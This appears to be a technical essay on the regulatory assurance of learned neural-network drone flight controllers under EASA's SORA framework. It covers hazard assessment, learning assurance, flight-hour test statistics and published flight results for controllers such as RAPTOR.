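This rate is twice EASA's example budget. But over a life of 500 flight hours, the designer would expect only 0.1 such losses per drone, so the event would not count as probable. A designer who relied only on the word "probable" could therefore leave out a fault that exceeds the budget by itself.

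The calculation also shows why it is hard to assign a failure rate to a network. Engineers can look up how often similar motors have failed, but a frozen network does not wear out as a motor does. It always gives the same command for the same inputs and memory, so its failure rate depends on how often the flight produces inputs that it handles badly. Flying the same network at windier sites would raise the rate.

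### A hazard assessment for the façade drone

With two points of ground risk credit, Case B reaches SAIL III, the lowest level at which EASA always expects a hazard assessment. A short draft of one might look like the table below, which assumes that the network replaces the whole PID cascade and that the pilot can switch back to the cascade. EASA takes the severity grades from a JARUS document, AMC RPAS.1309. Losing the aircraft without an expected death is graded hazardous, and a significant loss of safety margin is graded major.

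| What goes wrong | Likely effect | Severity | Possible design response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network stops sending commands | The drone tumbles within a second or so | Hazardous | A timer switches to the cascade after a few missed commands |
| The estimator reports a wrong position | The drone drifts into the wall or out of its volume | Hazardous | A separate position sensor raises an alarm, and the crew lands |
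| A chipped propeller makes the network overcorrect | The motors heat up and thrust margin falls | Major | A vibration limit triggers a landing |
| The crew loads the wrong parameter file | The drone may not fly at all, or may fly badly only in wind | Hazardous | The autopilot checks the file's digital fingerprint before take-off |
| The pilot switches back while the drone is tilted steeply | The cascade cannot recover in the height available | Hazardous | The designer tests handovers from extreme attitudes and sets a minimum height |
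| The sensors are right, but the network commands a steep tilt in a gust | The drone hits the façade and falls | Hazardous | An independent monitor limits tilt and speed near the wall |

No row is graded "catastrophic", even though wreckage could kill someone on the street, because EASA deliberately omits that grade up to SAIL IV. The SAIL already depends partly on the number of people below, so allowing for them again would count them twice. The designer's task is therefore to keep losses of control rare.

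Any drone engineer would recognize the first five rows. Each involves a broken component, a wrong sensor reading or a human mistake, which an engineer can cause on purpose to watch the response. The last row has no such trigger, because every part of the aircraft works and the designer may not know which gusts produce the bad command.

### A bad command with nothing broken

Aviation safety engineers distinguish failures from errors. A failure is an event that leaves a component unable to work as intended, such as a motor stopping. An error is a mistake in the requirements, the design or its implementation. EASA notes in its containment requirements that errors may cause failures but are not themselves failures.

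This distinction is hard to apply to a learned controller. The processor can carry out every multiplication correctly and still command a 50-degree tilt towards the wall. The network has then failed if "as intended" refers to how the designer wanted the drone to fly, but not if it refers to what the software was built to compute, because the trained parameters are the only exact specification it has. Under the second reading, a designer could show that no single failure leads to a crash by checking every motor, sensor and wire, without considering whether the network might give a bad command.

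EASA's requirements under OSO 5 partly support the second reading. At SAIL V and VI, EASA lists single failures and software development errors separately, which would be unnecessary if "failure" covered both. Below SAIL V, OSO 5 has no requirement about development errors. The SAIL II guidance on novel features, which is the part most likely to apply to a neural controller on a small site, also mentions only a probable failure.

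At SAIL III and IV, however, EASA requires the design to deal with a "malfunction or failure", which is broader. A functional hazard assessment also starts from what the aircraft must do, so it should include "the controller commands the wrong tilt" whether the cause is a broken sensor or a gap in the training. Losses of control also count toward the OSO 4 targets whatever their cause.

The gap is therefore real, but narrower than the definition suggests. From SAIL III upwards, a good hazard assessment would include the bad command. The remaining weak points are single-failure arguments and flights at SAIL I and II, where the designer may write nothing. An authority could close much of the gap by asking designers to treat the network as a component that may output anything at any time. That would push them towards an independent monitor, since nothing inside the network could then serve as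 the safeguard.

Failures in a learned controller are also harder to detect. At SAIL IV, EASA expects the strategy for detecting single failures to include pre-flight checks. These checks can reveal a failed sensor or the wrong parameter file, but not how the network will respond to a gust at 30 metres.

### Software standards and the 2022 proposal

At SAIL V and VI, the designer has to develop software to an accepted standard if an error in it could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic failure. The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, grades software from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. The developer has to meet more objectives at levels closer to A.

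Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, identified two main obstacles for neural networks. One is traceability. A programmer can connect a line of ordinary code to the requirement behind it, but nobody can say which requirement a particular network parameter serves. The other is test coverage. DO-178C requires developers of more critical software to measure how much of the code their tests exercise, which helps to reveal functions that nobody asked for. A layer of a network does little more than compute

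$$y = \sigma(Wx + b)$$

where $x$ is the input, $\sigma$ is a fixed function, and training sets the numbers in $W$ and $b$. Almost any input runs the same few lines. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a case in which one randomly chosen test covered 100% of the code. That result says almost nothing about the network, because its behaviour is in the numbers.

Dmitriev and colleagues proposed that engineers train the network as part of the wider system design, then give it to the software team as a finished set of detailed requirements. They targeted Level D, the second-lowest level in DO-178C, where the objectives for detailed requirements do not apply and the traceability problem therefore does not arise. They concluded that a developer could meet every Level D objective without new rules.

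The proposal by Dmitriev and colleagues was a useful starting point before regulators had written anything for machine learning, but it is of little help for flight controllers. Level D is for software whose failure has minor effects, so a network that can flip the aircraft does not belong at that level unless something more trustworthy can take over in time. The proposal also excludes systems that keep training in operation.

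DO-178C lets developers keep settings in a separate data file, provided they verify all the behaviour that the file produces. That is practical for a short table of settings, but Dmitriev and colleagues rejected the option because they considered it impossible for a large network. The option matters for drones because the PX4 version of RAPTOR keeps its parameters in such a file. RAPTOR has only 2084 parameters, so mathematical proof about parts of its behaviour is more plausible than for a large vision network, but no engineer could review the numbers by eye.

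### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA addresses these obstacles with learning assurance, a set of planned checks on the data, the training and the finished network. It describes these checks in Issue 02 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). The paper is not binding, and EASA says its objectives are not yet definitive or detailed guidance, but designers can use it to prepare for an approval. The façade drone example illustrates each step, with invented figures where a designer would need real ones.

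The designer begins by defining the operational design domain, the conditions in which the network is meant to work. For a flight controller, these include the state of the aircraft as well as the weather. The domain might cover gusts up to 12 m/s, a take-off mass between 2.0 and 2.6 kg, a battery above 30%, a distance of at least 2 m from the wall, sensor delays up to 20 ms and tilts up to 35 degrees when the network takes control. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby.vercel.app, 2026), EASA's 2026 draft treats this description as a "proxy" for traceability. The designer cannot trace an output to a rule, but can show that it occurred inside the declared conditions.

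That makes the boundaries important, and designers have little help in drawing them. Werner, Christensen and colleagues, in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, point out that EASA makes the operational design domain central to learning assurance without further guidance on it. Combinations are especially difficult. If the designer divides each of the six conditions above into five bands, there are

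$$5^6 = 15{,}625$$

combinations. A gust that is harmless in the open may be dangerous 2 m from a wall with a weak battery, so testing each condition separately would miss it.

EASA also requires data that are correct, complete and representative of real use. In imitation learning, the designer can check a fixed set of examples against these criteria. In reinforcement learning, the network produces its own examples by flying, and what it experiences depends on how well it already flies. The designer therefore has to apply the criteria to the simulator, for example by checking whether gusts near buildings are realistic and whether the range of simulated motors includes worn ones. A thousand samples spread over the domain above would cover at most 6.4% of the combinations, so the designer would need a reason to believe that the network behaves sensibly between them.

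During training, the designer records the network's structure, the software versions, the random starting values and the rule for choosing the final network. In reinforcement learning, the reward function deserves as much attention as a safety requirement, because it determines what the network learns to avoid. If the reward function doesn't penalise flying close to a wall, the network may learn to recover from gusts by swinging the drone towards the wall.

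The designer then has to show generalisation, meaning that the network performs about as well on new cases as on those used in training. For a single finished network, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the number $n$ of independent test flights needed to estimate its crash rate to within $\varepsilon$, with a chance $\alpha$ of being wrong:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

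The designer needs about 26,500 simulated flights to estimate the crash rate to within one percentage point with 99% confidence. If the designer uses the same flights to pick the best of 100 candidate networks, the number rises to about 49,500, because one candidate may have done well by chance. Estimating the rate to within a tenth of a percentage point takes 100 times as many flights. Rarer losses of control require different statistical methods, and all of these estimates apply only to the simulator.

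The test flights must also be independent. A controller acts hundreds of times a second, and each command affects the next state, so a million time steps from one flight count as far fewer than a million independent tests. The network also has to fly the tests itself. A designer who only compared the network's commands with stored examples from a good teacher would miss the states that the network's own mistakes lead to.

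Robustness testing covers small disturbances, such as noise in a sensor reading. For a network that classifies images, it is often enough that a slightly different picture gives the same answer. A controller needs more than that. Take a drone that corrects its distance $x$ from the target once per step by moving a multiple $c$ of the error:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - c\,x_k = (1-c)\,x_k$$

With $c = 0.5$ the error halves at each step, but with $c = 2.1$ the drone overshoots and the error grows by 10% at each step. Both controllers respond smoothly to small changes in the input, so both could pass a simple robustness test, but only the first stabilizes the drone. The designer therefore has to test the network together with the aircraft.

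After training, the designer implements the network on the drone's small processor, which may use different arithmetic from the workstation where the network passed its tests. The designer therefore compares the outputs of both versions on the same inputs and measures the time each command takes. A network with memory, like RAPTOR, needs this comparison over long sequences because a tiny rounding difference can carry forward from one step to the next. mefby.vercel.app describes EASA's overall process as a W. It adds a V for the data and training to the V that aviation engineers already use, which has requirements down one side and tests up the other.

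Checks continue after release. In a paper for a conference of aviation directors, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask how the applicant will detect falling performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour in service. The operator of the façade drone could log wind, tilt and position error on every flight and look for conditions outside the declared domain. This is practical, but someone has to examine the logs and have the power to stop the flights.

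### Whether the rules cover reinforcement learning

EASA's first proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07 of 10 November 2025, would create detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It leaves out reinforcement learning, according to Unmanned Airspace. The proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper, a 2026 draft, covers reinforcement learning but contains guidance rather than rules.

RAPTOR fits the narrower scope only formally. Its final network learned by imitation, but anyone checking the training data would also have to check the teachers that supplied it, their rewards and their simulators.

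EASA's levels of AI are also an awkward fit for learned flight controllers. Level 2 covers systems that act automatically under human oversight. The façade drone's pilot oversees its flight, but not the individual motor commands. EASA seems to have had other uses in mind. For drones, Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists detecting obstacles on delivery pads and avoiding other aircraft. Both are perception tasks, in which a network detects something and another part of the system selects the response.

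The proposal was still a long way from becoming law in September 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them. EASA had planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt the general framework to particular parts of aviation, but Ryan described it as still to come. This second proposal matters most for drones, because EASA's terms of reference for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list the main drone regulations, including 2019/947, among those the agency intends to amend. Until those regulations are amended, there are no AI requirements for SORA applicants to meet or authorities to enforce.

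An industry standard might fill the gap sooner. Since before 2022, a joint group of the European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE has been working on a process for developing AI for aircraft, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. The group was on the programme of EASA's AI Days in August 2025 (EASA, 2025), and Waller's slides from November 2025 still show it as a working group. EASA's September 2026 review of its AI work does not mention a finished standard. A published standard would help an applicant only after the authority had accepted it.

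### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not fill the gap either. Its requirements for "high-risk" AI do not bind drone manufacturers directly, because the Act lists drones among the products that keep their own sectoral rules. The requirements cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, among other things. High-risk AI includes AI that serves as a safety component of certain products, and a network that keeps a drone in the air looks like such a component.

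The high-risk requirements apply indirectly, through Article 108, which amended the EU's civil aviation regulation. The European Commission must now take them into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. Until it adopts such rules, the designer of the façade drone doesn't have to show compliance with these requirements.

In July 2026, the EU extended the duty by adding the same new paragraph to seven more articles of the aviation regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The legislators call this a technical correction, and EUR-Lex lists the amendment as in force (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). It makes little difference to drones, because Article 108 already covered the Commission's powers over unmanned aircraft.

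For now, the "high-risk AI" label affects EASA's rulemaking programme more than any application for an operational authorisation, although drone operators who hear it applied to their neural controller may expect to need a new certificate.

### What a sound process can show

Suppose the designer of the façade drone follows every step of learning assurance anyway. How much should an authority trust the result?

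DO-178C, the software standard used in crewed aviation, does not produce a failure rate. Regulators instead accept that careful requirements, reviews and tests make serious errors unlikely, and it would be inconsistent to dismiss the same kind of evidence just because the software is a neural network. Process records are also needed to interpret other evidence. A thousand hours of safe flight are much weaker evidence if nobody knows which parameter file was used, and a good test score means little if the designer used the same test to choose the network.

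When engineers review a conventional controller, they can trace a requirement such as "never tilt more than 35 degrees" to the line of code that enforces it. They can't do this with a neural network, where they have only a few thousand numbers and a set of test results to examine. Even a network with flawless documentation could still fail in a combination of gust, nearby wall and battery level that nobody simulated.

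According to mefby.vercel.app, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system and aims instead to bound and manage the uncertainty. That is reasonable, but how well it works depends on the bounds. If the designer defines the operational design domain by wind and mass, turbulence at the corner of a building can still make the drone lose control within the declared conditions.

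EASA's draft may also include a concept called net safety benefit, under which a system that makes operations safer overall than before could qualify for an assurance level one step lower. The reduction would never apply where the system's failure would be among the most catastrophic. A network that recovers from gusts better than the PID cascade seems a natural candidate, but the designer would first have to prove the benefit, and process records alone could not do that.

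One way to connect the process to behaviour is to write the case as an explicit argument, with a claim, the evidence for it and the assumptions that link them. This makes gaps easier to find, because a reviewer can check what supports each claim. AMLAS is an existing method of this kind for machine learning, and *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning, using the example of a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without a collision. A multirotor would be a harder case because it falls if it stops its motors, while the vehicle can usually stop when something goes wrong.

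An authority could also measure how much the documented process determines the controller's behaviour. The designer would train the network ten times with the same records, changing only the random starting values, and run all ten versions through the same tests. If they behave alike near the wall, the process probably explains much of their behaviour. If two crash in gusts that the other eight survive, the authority can't use the file to tell which ones are safe. For a controller as small as one of RAPTOR's teachers, ten training runs would take about five hours on a laptop.

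## Evidence from accumulated flight hours

A designer who can't explain how a network works can instead fly the drone for many hours and count how often it loses control. EASA calls this functional test-based (FTB) evidence. The drone must fly without a loss of control for 30 hours for SAIL I, 300 for SAIL II or 3,000 for SAIL III. EASA considers the method especially useful to operators who don't work closely with the designer or lack the design details, and many buyers of a drone with a learned controller will be in that position.

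### The rule of three

The hours follow from the loss-of-control rate that each SAIL permits. EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022), which applies the method to EASA's design standard for light drones, puts this rate at $10^{-\text{SAIL}}$ per flight hour, or one loss per 1,000 hours at SAIL III. Suppose a drone loses control at a constant rate $p$, and each hour is independent of the others. Its chance of flying $n$ hours without a loss is

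$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

For a drone exactly at the limit to have only a 5% chance of getting through, this must equal 0.05, which gives

$$n = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

With $p = 0.001$, the answer is 2,996 hours, which EASA rounds to 3,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A drone with a worse rate would fail the test at least 95 times in 100, but this does not mean that a drone with a clean record has a 95% chance of being good enough.

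| SAIL | Highest permitted rate | Hours without a loss | Time for ten drones flying ten hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 in 10 hours | 30 | Under a day |
| II | 1 in 100 hours | 300 | 3 days |
| III | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 30 days |
| IV | 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 300 days |
| V | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | About 8 years |

A drone that only just meets its target will nearly always fail the test. At SAIL III, a drone that loses control once in 10,000 hours on average has a 26% chance of failing. To have a 95% chance of passing, a drone needs to average no more than one loss of control in about 58,000 hours.

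Many companies and authorities thought 3,000 hours was too many. In the published comments on EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS*, the Spanish aviation authority suggested 300 hours and the company Robots Expert Finland suggested about 700. EASA kept 3,000 as the nominal figure but allowed some flexibility, such as replacing some flight hours with ground or laboratory tests. The formula supports EASA's decision, because a designer with no losses in 300 hours could only claim fewer than one loss per 100 hours, which is the SAIL II target, and 700 hours would bring that to about one per 230 hours.

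### The cost of a loss

A test that tolerates one loss has to be longer. The chance of at most one loss in $n$ hours is

$$e^{-pn}(1 + pn)$$

and setting this to 0.05 gives $n \approx 4.74/p$, or about 4,740 hours at SAIL III. The designer has to choose this plan in advance. If the designer plans for 3,000 hours, has a loss and only then extends the test to 4,740, a drone exactly at the limit has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

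EASA does not use this formula. EASA's figures assume no losses, and a designer who has a failure during the campaign is required to record it and check it against the pass criteria. If the failure breaches the criteria, the designer has to find the root cause and agree on any changes with EASA. If a change casts doubt on the earlier hours, the designer has to run additional tests before the count resumes where it stopped. In extreme cases, the designer has to repeat the whole campaign.

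The FAA objected in its comments that flight hours from a design that kept changing would not be a valid sample. This objection is more serious for a neural network than for most parts of a drone. Replacing a cracked motor mount with a stronger one probably won't make the drone worse in gusts. But retraining a network because the drone crashed in a gust may change every parameter, and the new version may handle fast descents worse than the old one.

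Restarting the count after every loss is safer, but a designer who keeps trying can still pass by luck. Suppose the designer retrains the network after each loss and every version is exactly at the permitted limit. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes within 14 attempts is slightly above 50%. An authority looking at a clean record should therefore ask how many earlier versions failed.

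### Conditions for credit

An operator who wants credit for the designer's hours has to show that they match the planned operation. EASA sets these conditions, shown here with examples for the façade drone:

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| The flights cover the full range of the operation, including its limits | Flights in the strongest permitted gust, 2 m from a wall, on a weak battery |
| The crew follow the same procedures and have the same training | The same rules for switching from the network to the PID cascade |
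| The operator's maintenance is based on the designer's instructions used in the tests | The same interval for replacing propellers |
| The designer uses enough aircraft and sets life limits for parts that wear out | No motor flies longer than the longest-serving motor in the tests |
| The aircraft has the same configuration, or the designer confirms that the differences don't matter | The same parameter file |

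The ASTM standard that EASA uses for planning these tests requires at least three aircraft. A larger fleet shows how much motors, frames and sensors vary, but it doesn't provide more samples of the network, because every drone carries the same one. Flying fewer hours per drone also provides less evidence about wear. If 30 drones fly 100 hours each, the tests don't show how the network performs with a motor that has run for 300 hours.

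The choice of pilots can also make the controller look safer than it is. EASA wants the test plan to allow for operators whose pilots have limited experience, although more skilled pilots may be needed to test the limits. An expert who switches to the cascade half a second sooner than an ordinary pilot could save the drone from a bad command, and the record would then omit a loss that customers would have suffered.

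The hours can count towards several safety objectives, including crew procedures, the pilot's interface and, at SAIL III, the drone's ability to cope with adverse environmental conditions. The last is the most relevant to a flight controller. OSO 5 has no flight-hours alternative, so a SAIL III designer still needs the hazard assessment. EASA also says in its 2022 document that flight hours only partly cover system safety, and that development assurance, for example, needs other evidence. Tests in which the designer deliberately causes failures may help with OSO 5, but EASA leaves their credit to be decided case by case.

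In a notice reproduced in sUAS News' *Means of compliance for the design of UAS operated in SAIL III* (2024), EASA tells applicants who want to use flight hours for SAIL III to contact their national competent authority for guidance.

### Moving from SAIL II to SAIL III

An operator can also build up the hours through ordinary work. In EASA's example, an operator with a SAIL II authorisation flies over areas with up to 500 people per km². After 3,000 hours without a loss of control, the authority could allow SAIL III flights over areas with up to 5,000 people per km², with everything else unchanged. EASA bases this on "reliability growth", though the drone need not become any more reliable for the added hours to give the operator more evidence.

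The façade contractor could do this by starting in the suburbs. With two points of ground risk credit, the drone has a GRC of 3 where there are fewer than 5,000 people per km², so in ARC-a or ARC-b the flight is SAIL II. The busy street in Case B is one population band higher and needs SAIL III. Two drones, each flying five hours a day on 200 days a year, would reach a combined 3,000 hours in 18 months while earning the contractor money. Several contractors could pool their hours if they convinced the authority that their aircraft, procedures and training were equivalent. For a learned controller, they would also have to check that all their drones had flown with the same parameter file.

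This works only for a drone that loses control much less often than its first authorisation allows. A drone that only just met the SAIL II target would lose control about 30 times in 3,000 hours.

The contractor also has to show that the denser area brings no new hazards, or address any it does bring through tests or analysis. City centres tend to have taller buildings, stronger gusts at the corners and poorer satellite reception, so a record of flights around two-storey houses may be weak evidence of how the drone will fly beside a 40 m façade. With a PID cascade, an engineer can estimate from the equations how the drone would respond to a stronger gust. A network may respond quite differently once the gusts exceed those in its training, so the contractor would probably need new tests from the designer before moving into the city.

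### Monthly retraining

Suppose a company flies ten drones for ten hours a day and retrains the network every 30 days. If each version counts as new, the company completes its 3,000 hours on the day it replaces the network. If bad weather grounds the drones on five of those days, each version gets only 2,500 hours, which supports a rate of about 1 in 830. The company could fly for years without a loss and never have a long enough record for the version in use.

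The company might ask the authority to combine the flight hours of several versions. If six versions each fly 500 hours without a loss of control, the total is 3,000 hours, but the rule of three then limits only their average rate, to 1 loss of control per 1,000 hours. The latest version could lose control once in 167 hours without the average exceeding that limit, if the first five never lost control. Combining the hours makes sense only if the company can show that a new version is no worse than the old ones.

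EASA requires the designer to freeze the configuration before the flights begin. The FAA warned in its comments that makers of light drones are constantly working on changes and that a later model soon replaces a "frozen" design. EASA replied that a change does not generally require another 3,000 hours and that dedicated tests can address it where needed. This is reasonable for a new radio antenna, because an engineer can list the functions it affects, but retraining can affect everything the network does.

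A company with 100 drones could fly 3,000 hours in three days, so the method favours companies with large fleets over small developers. It also favours controllers that rarely change.

### What a clean record can hide

The great advantage of flight-hour evidence is that it includes every loss of control, whatever the cause, so the designer does not have to decide whether a bad command from a working network is a failure or an error, or trace it to a parameter. EASA goes further in its reply to a comment from Azur Drones, arguing that if the designer carries out the flight hours properly, one could reasonably conclude that no single failure leads to a loss of control, or that any such failure is rare enough.

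The UK CAA's *GM1 Article 11 Annex E* is more cautious about software, warning that some software-based systems cannot be assessed accurately by operating time. It recommends other methods for them, such as model checking and measuring how much of the code's logic the tests exercise. Code coverage reveals little about a neural network, but the CAA's concern about operating time is valid, because an hour in calm air wears a motor but hardly tests a network's response to gusts.

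The conditions during the test therefore have to resemble those in service. Imagine that strong winds make up 5% of the façade drone's flying time over a year, and that the network loses control once in every 20 hours of strong wind:

$$0.05 \times \frac{1}{20} = 0.0025\ \text{losses of control per flight hour}$$

That is 2.5 times the SAIL III limit. A representative test would include 150 hours of strong wind and would almost certainly expose the problem, but a test completed in one calm month would include none, and the drone could easily pass. The designer could spread the flights over the year, or the operator could accept a limit on wind speed. Omitting conditions that are also rare in service weakens the claim less, because they add little to the overall rate.

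The formula also requires independent hours, which is doubtful when a fleet flies together. Suppose ten drones always fly in the same wind, and the wind alone determines whether the network loses control. All ten then have the same outcome, so their 3,000 flight hours provide only as much evidence as 300 hours from one drone, enough to support a rate of 1 in 100 but not 1 in 1,000. EASA assumes a binomial distribution, which requires independent trials, and states that the applicant doesn't have to demonstrate this assumption. An authority could reduce the problem by asking for flights at different sites and on different days.

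Flight hours are also a poor measure for events that happen once per flight. The FAA pointed out that 3,000 hours could include very different numbers of take-offs and landings. There would be 9,000 take-offs if each flight lasted 20 minutes, but only 1,000 if each lasted three hours. For the façade drone, the switch from the network back to the cascade is just as important. If the pilot makes that switch once every ten hours, 3,000 hours include 300 switches, and the designer can claim only that fewer than 1 in 100 goes wrong. Tests that trigger the switch repeatedly would be a cheaper way to estimate how often it fails.

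### The limit at SAIL IV

EASA contradicts itself about whether FTB methods can be used at SAIL IV. In its main explanation, it describes them as "not considered feasible" from SAIL IV upwards. But in the headings for operational procedures (OSO 8) and crew coordination (OSO 16), it allows them "up to and including IV", and in a comment under OSO 16 it rules out only SAIL V and VI.

EASA's earlier 2022 document partly resolves this by limiting the method to SAIL III and below. EASA revised the wording after a company complained that the draft was unclear on this point. The conflicting headings concern the crew's work, not the aircraft. Even on the generous reading, a SAIL IV operator could use flight hours to support its procedures but would still need EASA's design verification report for the drone.

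Britain allows flight hours as evidence of design at SAIL IV. Under the UK CAA's *OSO 4*, an applicant can fly at least 30,000 hours instead of meeting an airworthiness design standard. Ten drones each flying ten hours a day could do this in 300 days, but the network would have to stay the same throughout. The applicant would still need a safety assessment and a strategy for detecting failures, because the UK CAA's *OSO 5* has no flight-hour alternative.

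### Statistical certification of the network

A designer could also estimate how often the network's output is wrong by testing it directly on many inputs. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate of this kind for high-risk AI. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability, $\delta$, and the range of inputs where it applies. The developer then estimates the failure rate by sampling, without access to the network's parameters. Levy and Perl argue that no major AI regulation defines acceptable risk in numbers. SORA already does this for drones, through the loss-of-control rate attached to each SAIL.

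The RoMA sampling method was designed for networks that sort inputs into categories. It makes many slightly altered copies of an input and, for each copy, records the network's highest confidence in any wrong category. It then tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution, transforming them if necessary. If they do, the fitted distribution gives the probability that a score exceeds the failure threshold. An extension, gRoMA, repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin of error.

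Levy and Perl cite a comparison of RoMA's estimates with exact calculations on small networks of 300 neurons, built for an aircraft collision avoidance system. The estimates were within 1% of the exact probabilities and took under 16 minutes, whereas the exact method took hours. That accuracy is good for measuring general robustness, but an error of one percentage point would be ten times a failure-rate limit of 1 in 1,000.

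The critical assumption is that the scores follow a normal distribution. A flight controller has no wrong category to score, so a designer would need another measure, such as the drone's largest tilt in a gust. Suppose the tilts average 15 degrees with a standard deviation of 4, and the drone loses control beyond 35. That limit is five standard deviations above the average, so under a normal distribution the probability of exceeding it in a gust is about 3 in 10 million. A designer could get that figure from a thousand gusts without seeing a tilt close to 35 degrees. If the network also has a rare fault that flips the drone in one gust in 5,000, the thousand samples will probably miss it, and the true risk will be hundreds of times higher than the estimate. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, which would lead to an unsafe system being certified.

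Hoeffding's inequality does not rely on a normal approximation, but it requires far more samples. To support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence and no observed failures, it requires about 1.5 million samples, whereas the rule of three requires 3,000. It requires more because it does not take into account that failures are rare.

Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with a car's automatic braking system and a limit of one failure in a billion hours. They divide the risk among conditions such as glare and a scratched lens, and weight each by how often the car meets it:

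$$P_{\text{total}} \approx \sum_i \omega_i\, P(\text{failure} \mid \text{condition } i) \leq \delta$$

The same reasoning applies in the strong-wind example, and an authority could use it to decide how many test hours each kind of weather needs. But the braking example is a proof of concept. Levy and Perl do not report a measured failure rate for a real braking system, which they say a full validation would require.

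The certificate would not cover conditions outside the tested range, and a significant update would require a new certificate. To get it, the developer would only have to sample the new version against the same limits, which could take far less time than another month of flying. For a flight controller, most of those samples would have to come from simulated flights, so the result would depend on how closely the simulator matched the real drone.

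## Evidence from simulation and flight experiments

If the façade drone meets a severe gust once every five hours, it needs 500 flight hours to meet 100 of them. In an experiment, the designer can create the gust, add weight or weaken a motor, and repeat the test many times in a day. Researchers have done this with frozen learned controllers, mostly on small quadrotors and often only in simulation. They usually report tracking error, the distance between the drone and its target, as a root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight. But a drone can follow its path to within 3 cm on 99 flights and hit the wall on the hundredth, so tracking error doesn't measure how often a drone loses control, which is the rate SORA limits.

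### From one racetrack to ten aircraft

*Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes a drone that beat human champions. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) lists this among exciting recent results. *MonoRace* (2026) describes a later champion-level winner that relied on a single camera.

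A learned controller's success in racing is weak evidence that it is suited to inspection work. Eschmann and colleagues note that racing researchers routinely fit a network to one aircraft and one track, and have to retrain it when either changes. A racing team can also accept an occasional crash if the drone wins often enough.

RAPTOR removes the dependence on a single aircraft. Eschmann and colleagues flew the same 2084-parameter network on ten real quadrotors, for five laps of each of two figure-eight paths. The average error was 0.11 m when a lap took 10 seconds and 0.20 m when it took 5.5 seconds. On the Crazyflie, a palm-sized research quadrotor, the error on the faster path was 0.19 m, slightly worse than the 0.17 m of a network trained for that aircraft alone. The comparison did not include a conventional controller.

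Outdoors, a larger drone flew at up to 10 m/s in a 7 m/s wind with gusts of 10 m/s and showed no sign of instability. It also hovered with 1.2 kg of water bottles attached. In another test, a drone struck from below tilted past 90 degrees and recovered after losing some height. The figure-eight results come from about 13 minutes of real flight across the ten aircraft. Eschmann and colleagues also flew many times until the battery was empty, but they do not report the total number of flights or crashes.

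RAPTOR then became an optional module for PX4. In the module's documentation, Eschmann and colleagues report speeds above 17 m/s and "zero crashes", again without giving the number of flights. PX4's *Neural Network Control* still marks both RAPTOR and the autopilot's other neural module as experimental.

### How a network with fixed parameters adapts

At each step, RAPTOR receives the drone's measured state $s_t$ and its own previous command $a_{t-1}$. It updates a memory $h$ of 16 numbers and calculates the next command:

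$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, s_t, a_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = g_\theta(h_t)$$

The parameters $\theta$ stay fixed, so any adaptation has to happen in the memory. If doubling a command quadruples the acceleration, the memory can come to reflect the nonlinear relationship between command and thrust. It can also come to reflect a delay if every response arrives one step late.

Eschmann and colleagues tested this by fitting a linear formula to predict an aircraft's thrust-to-weight ratio from the network's memory alone. On simulated flights not used in the fitting, the formula explained about 95% of the variation, and its estimates improved during each flight. Training did not require the network to output the ratio.

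Adaptation through the network's memory can also go wrong. Some of the small quadrotors bobbed up and down, probably because their velocity readings came from an external camera system and arrived late. Eschmann and colleagues reproduced the bobbing in simulation with delays of 10 to 30 ms, and reduced it on the real aircraft by adding accelerometer data. They concluded that the network relies too heavily on velocity, and they mention drift in satellite positioning as another possible cause of problems. Such drift matters for façade work, where satellite reception is often poor.

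### Learned and conventional control compared

Kunapuli and colleagues argue that many earlier comparisons favoured the learned controller. Researchers had trained it on the task itself, with a precise score to improve, but had tuned the conventional controller by hand, often for hovering. Some had also left out the conventional controller's information about the path ahead. The team corrected all three problems in simulation, using reinforcement learning for one controller and automatic tuning for the other, an equation-based relative of the PID cascade. These are the average tracking errors over 1,000 simulated flights per test:

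| Test | Learned | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Standard quadrotor | 0.119 m | 0.158 m |
| Mass, inertia and thrust vary by up to 20%, in training and test | 0.119 m | 0.161 m |
| Realistic motors, in training and test | 0.164 m | 0.183 m |
| Realistic motors in the test only | 0.856 m | 0.234 m |

In the first three tests, the learned controller was slightly better on average. It recovered faster from a bad starting position, while the conventional controller settled closer to the target. Accurate settling would matter more to a contractor taking photographs in calm air, and quick recovery to one working in gusts. On the standard quadrotor, the conventional controller's errors also varied more from flight to flight, with a standard deviation of 0.20 m compared with 0.05 m for the learned controller, which matters because bad flights cause accidents.

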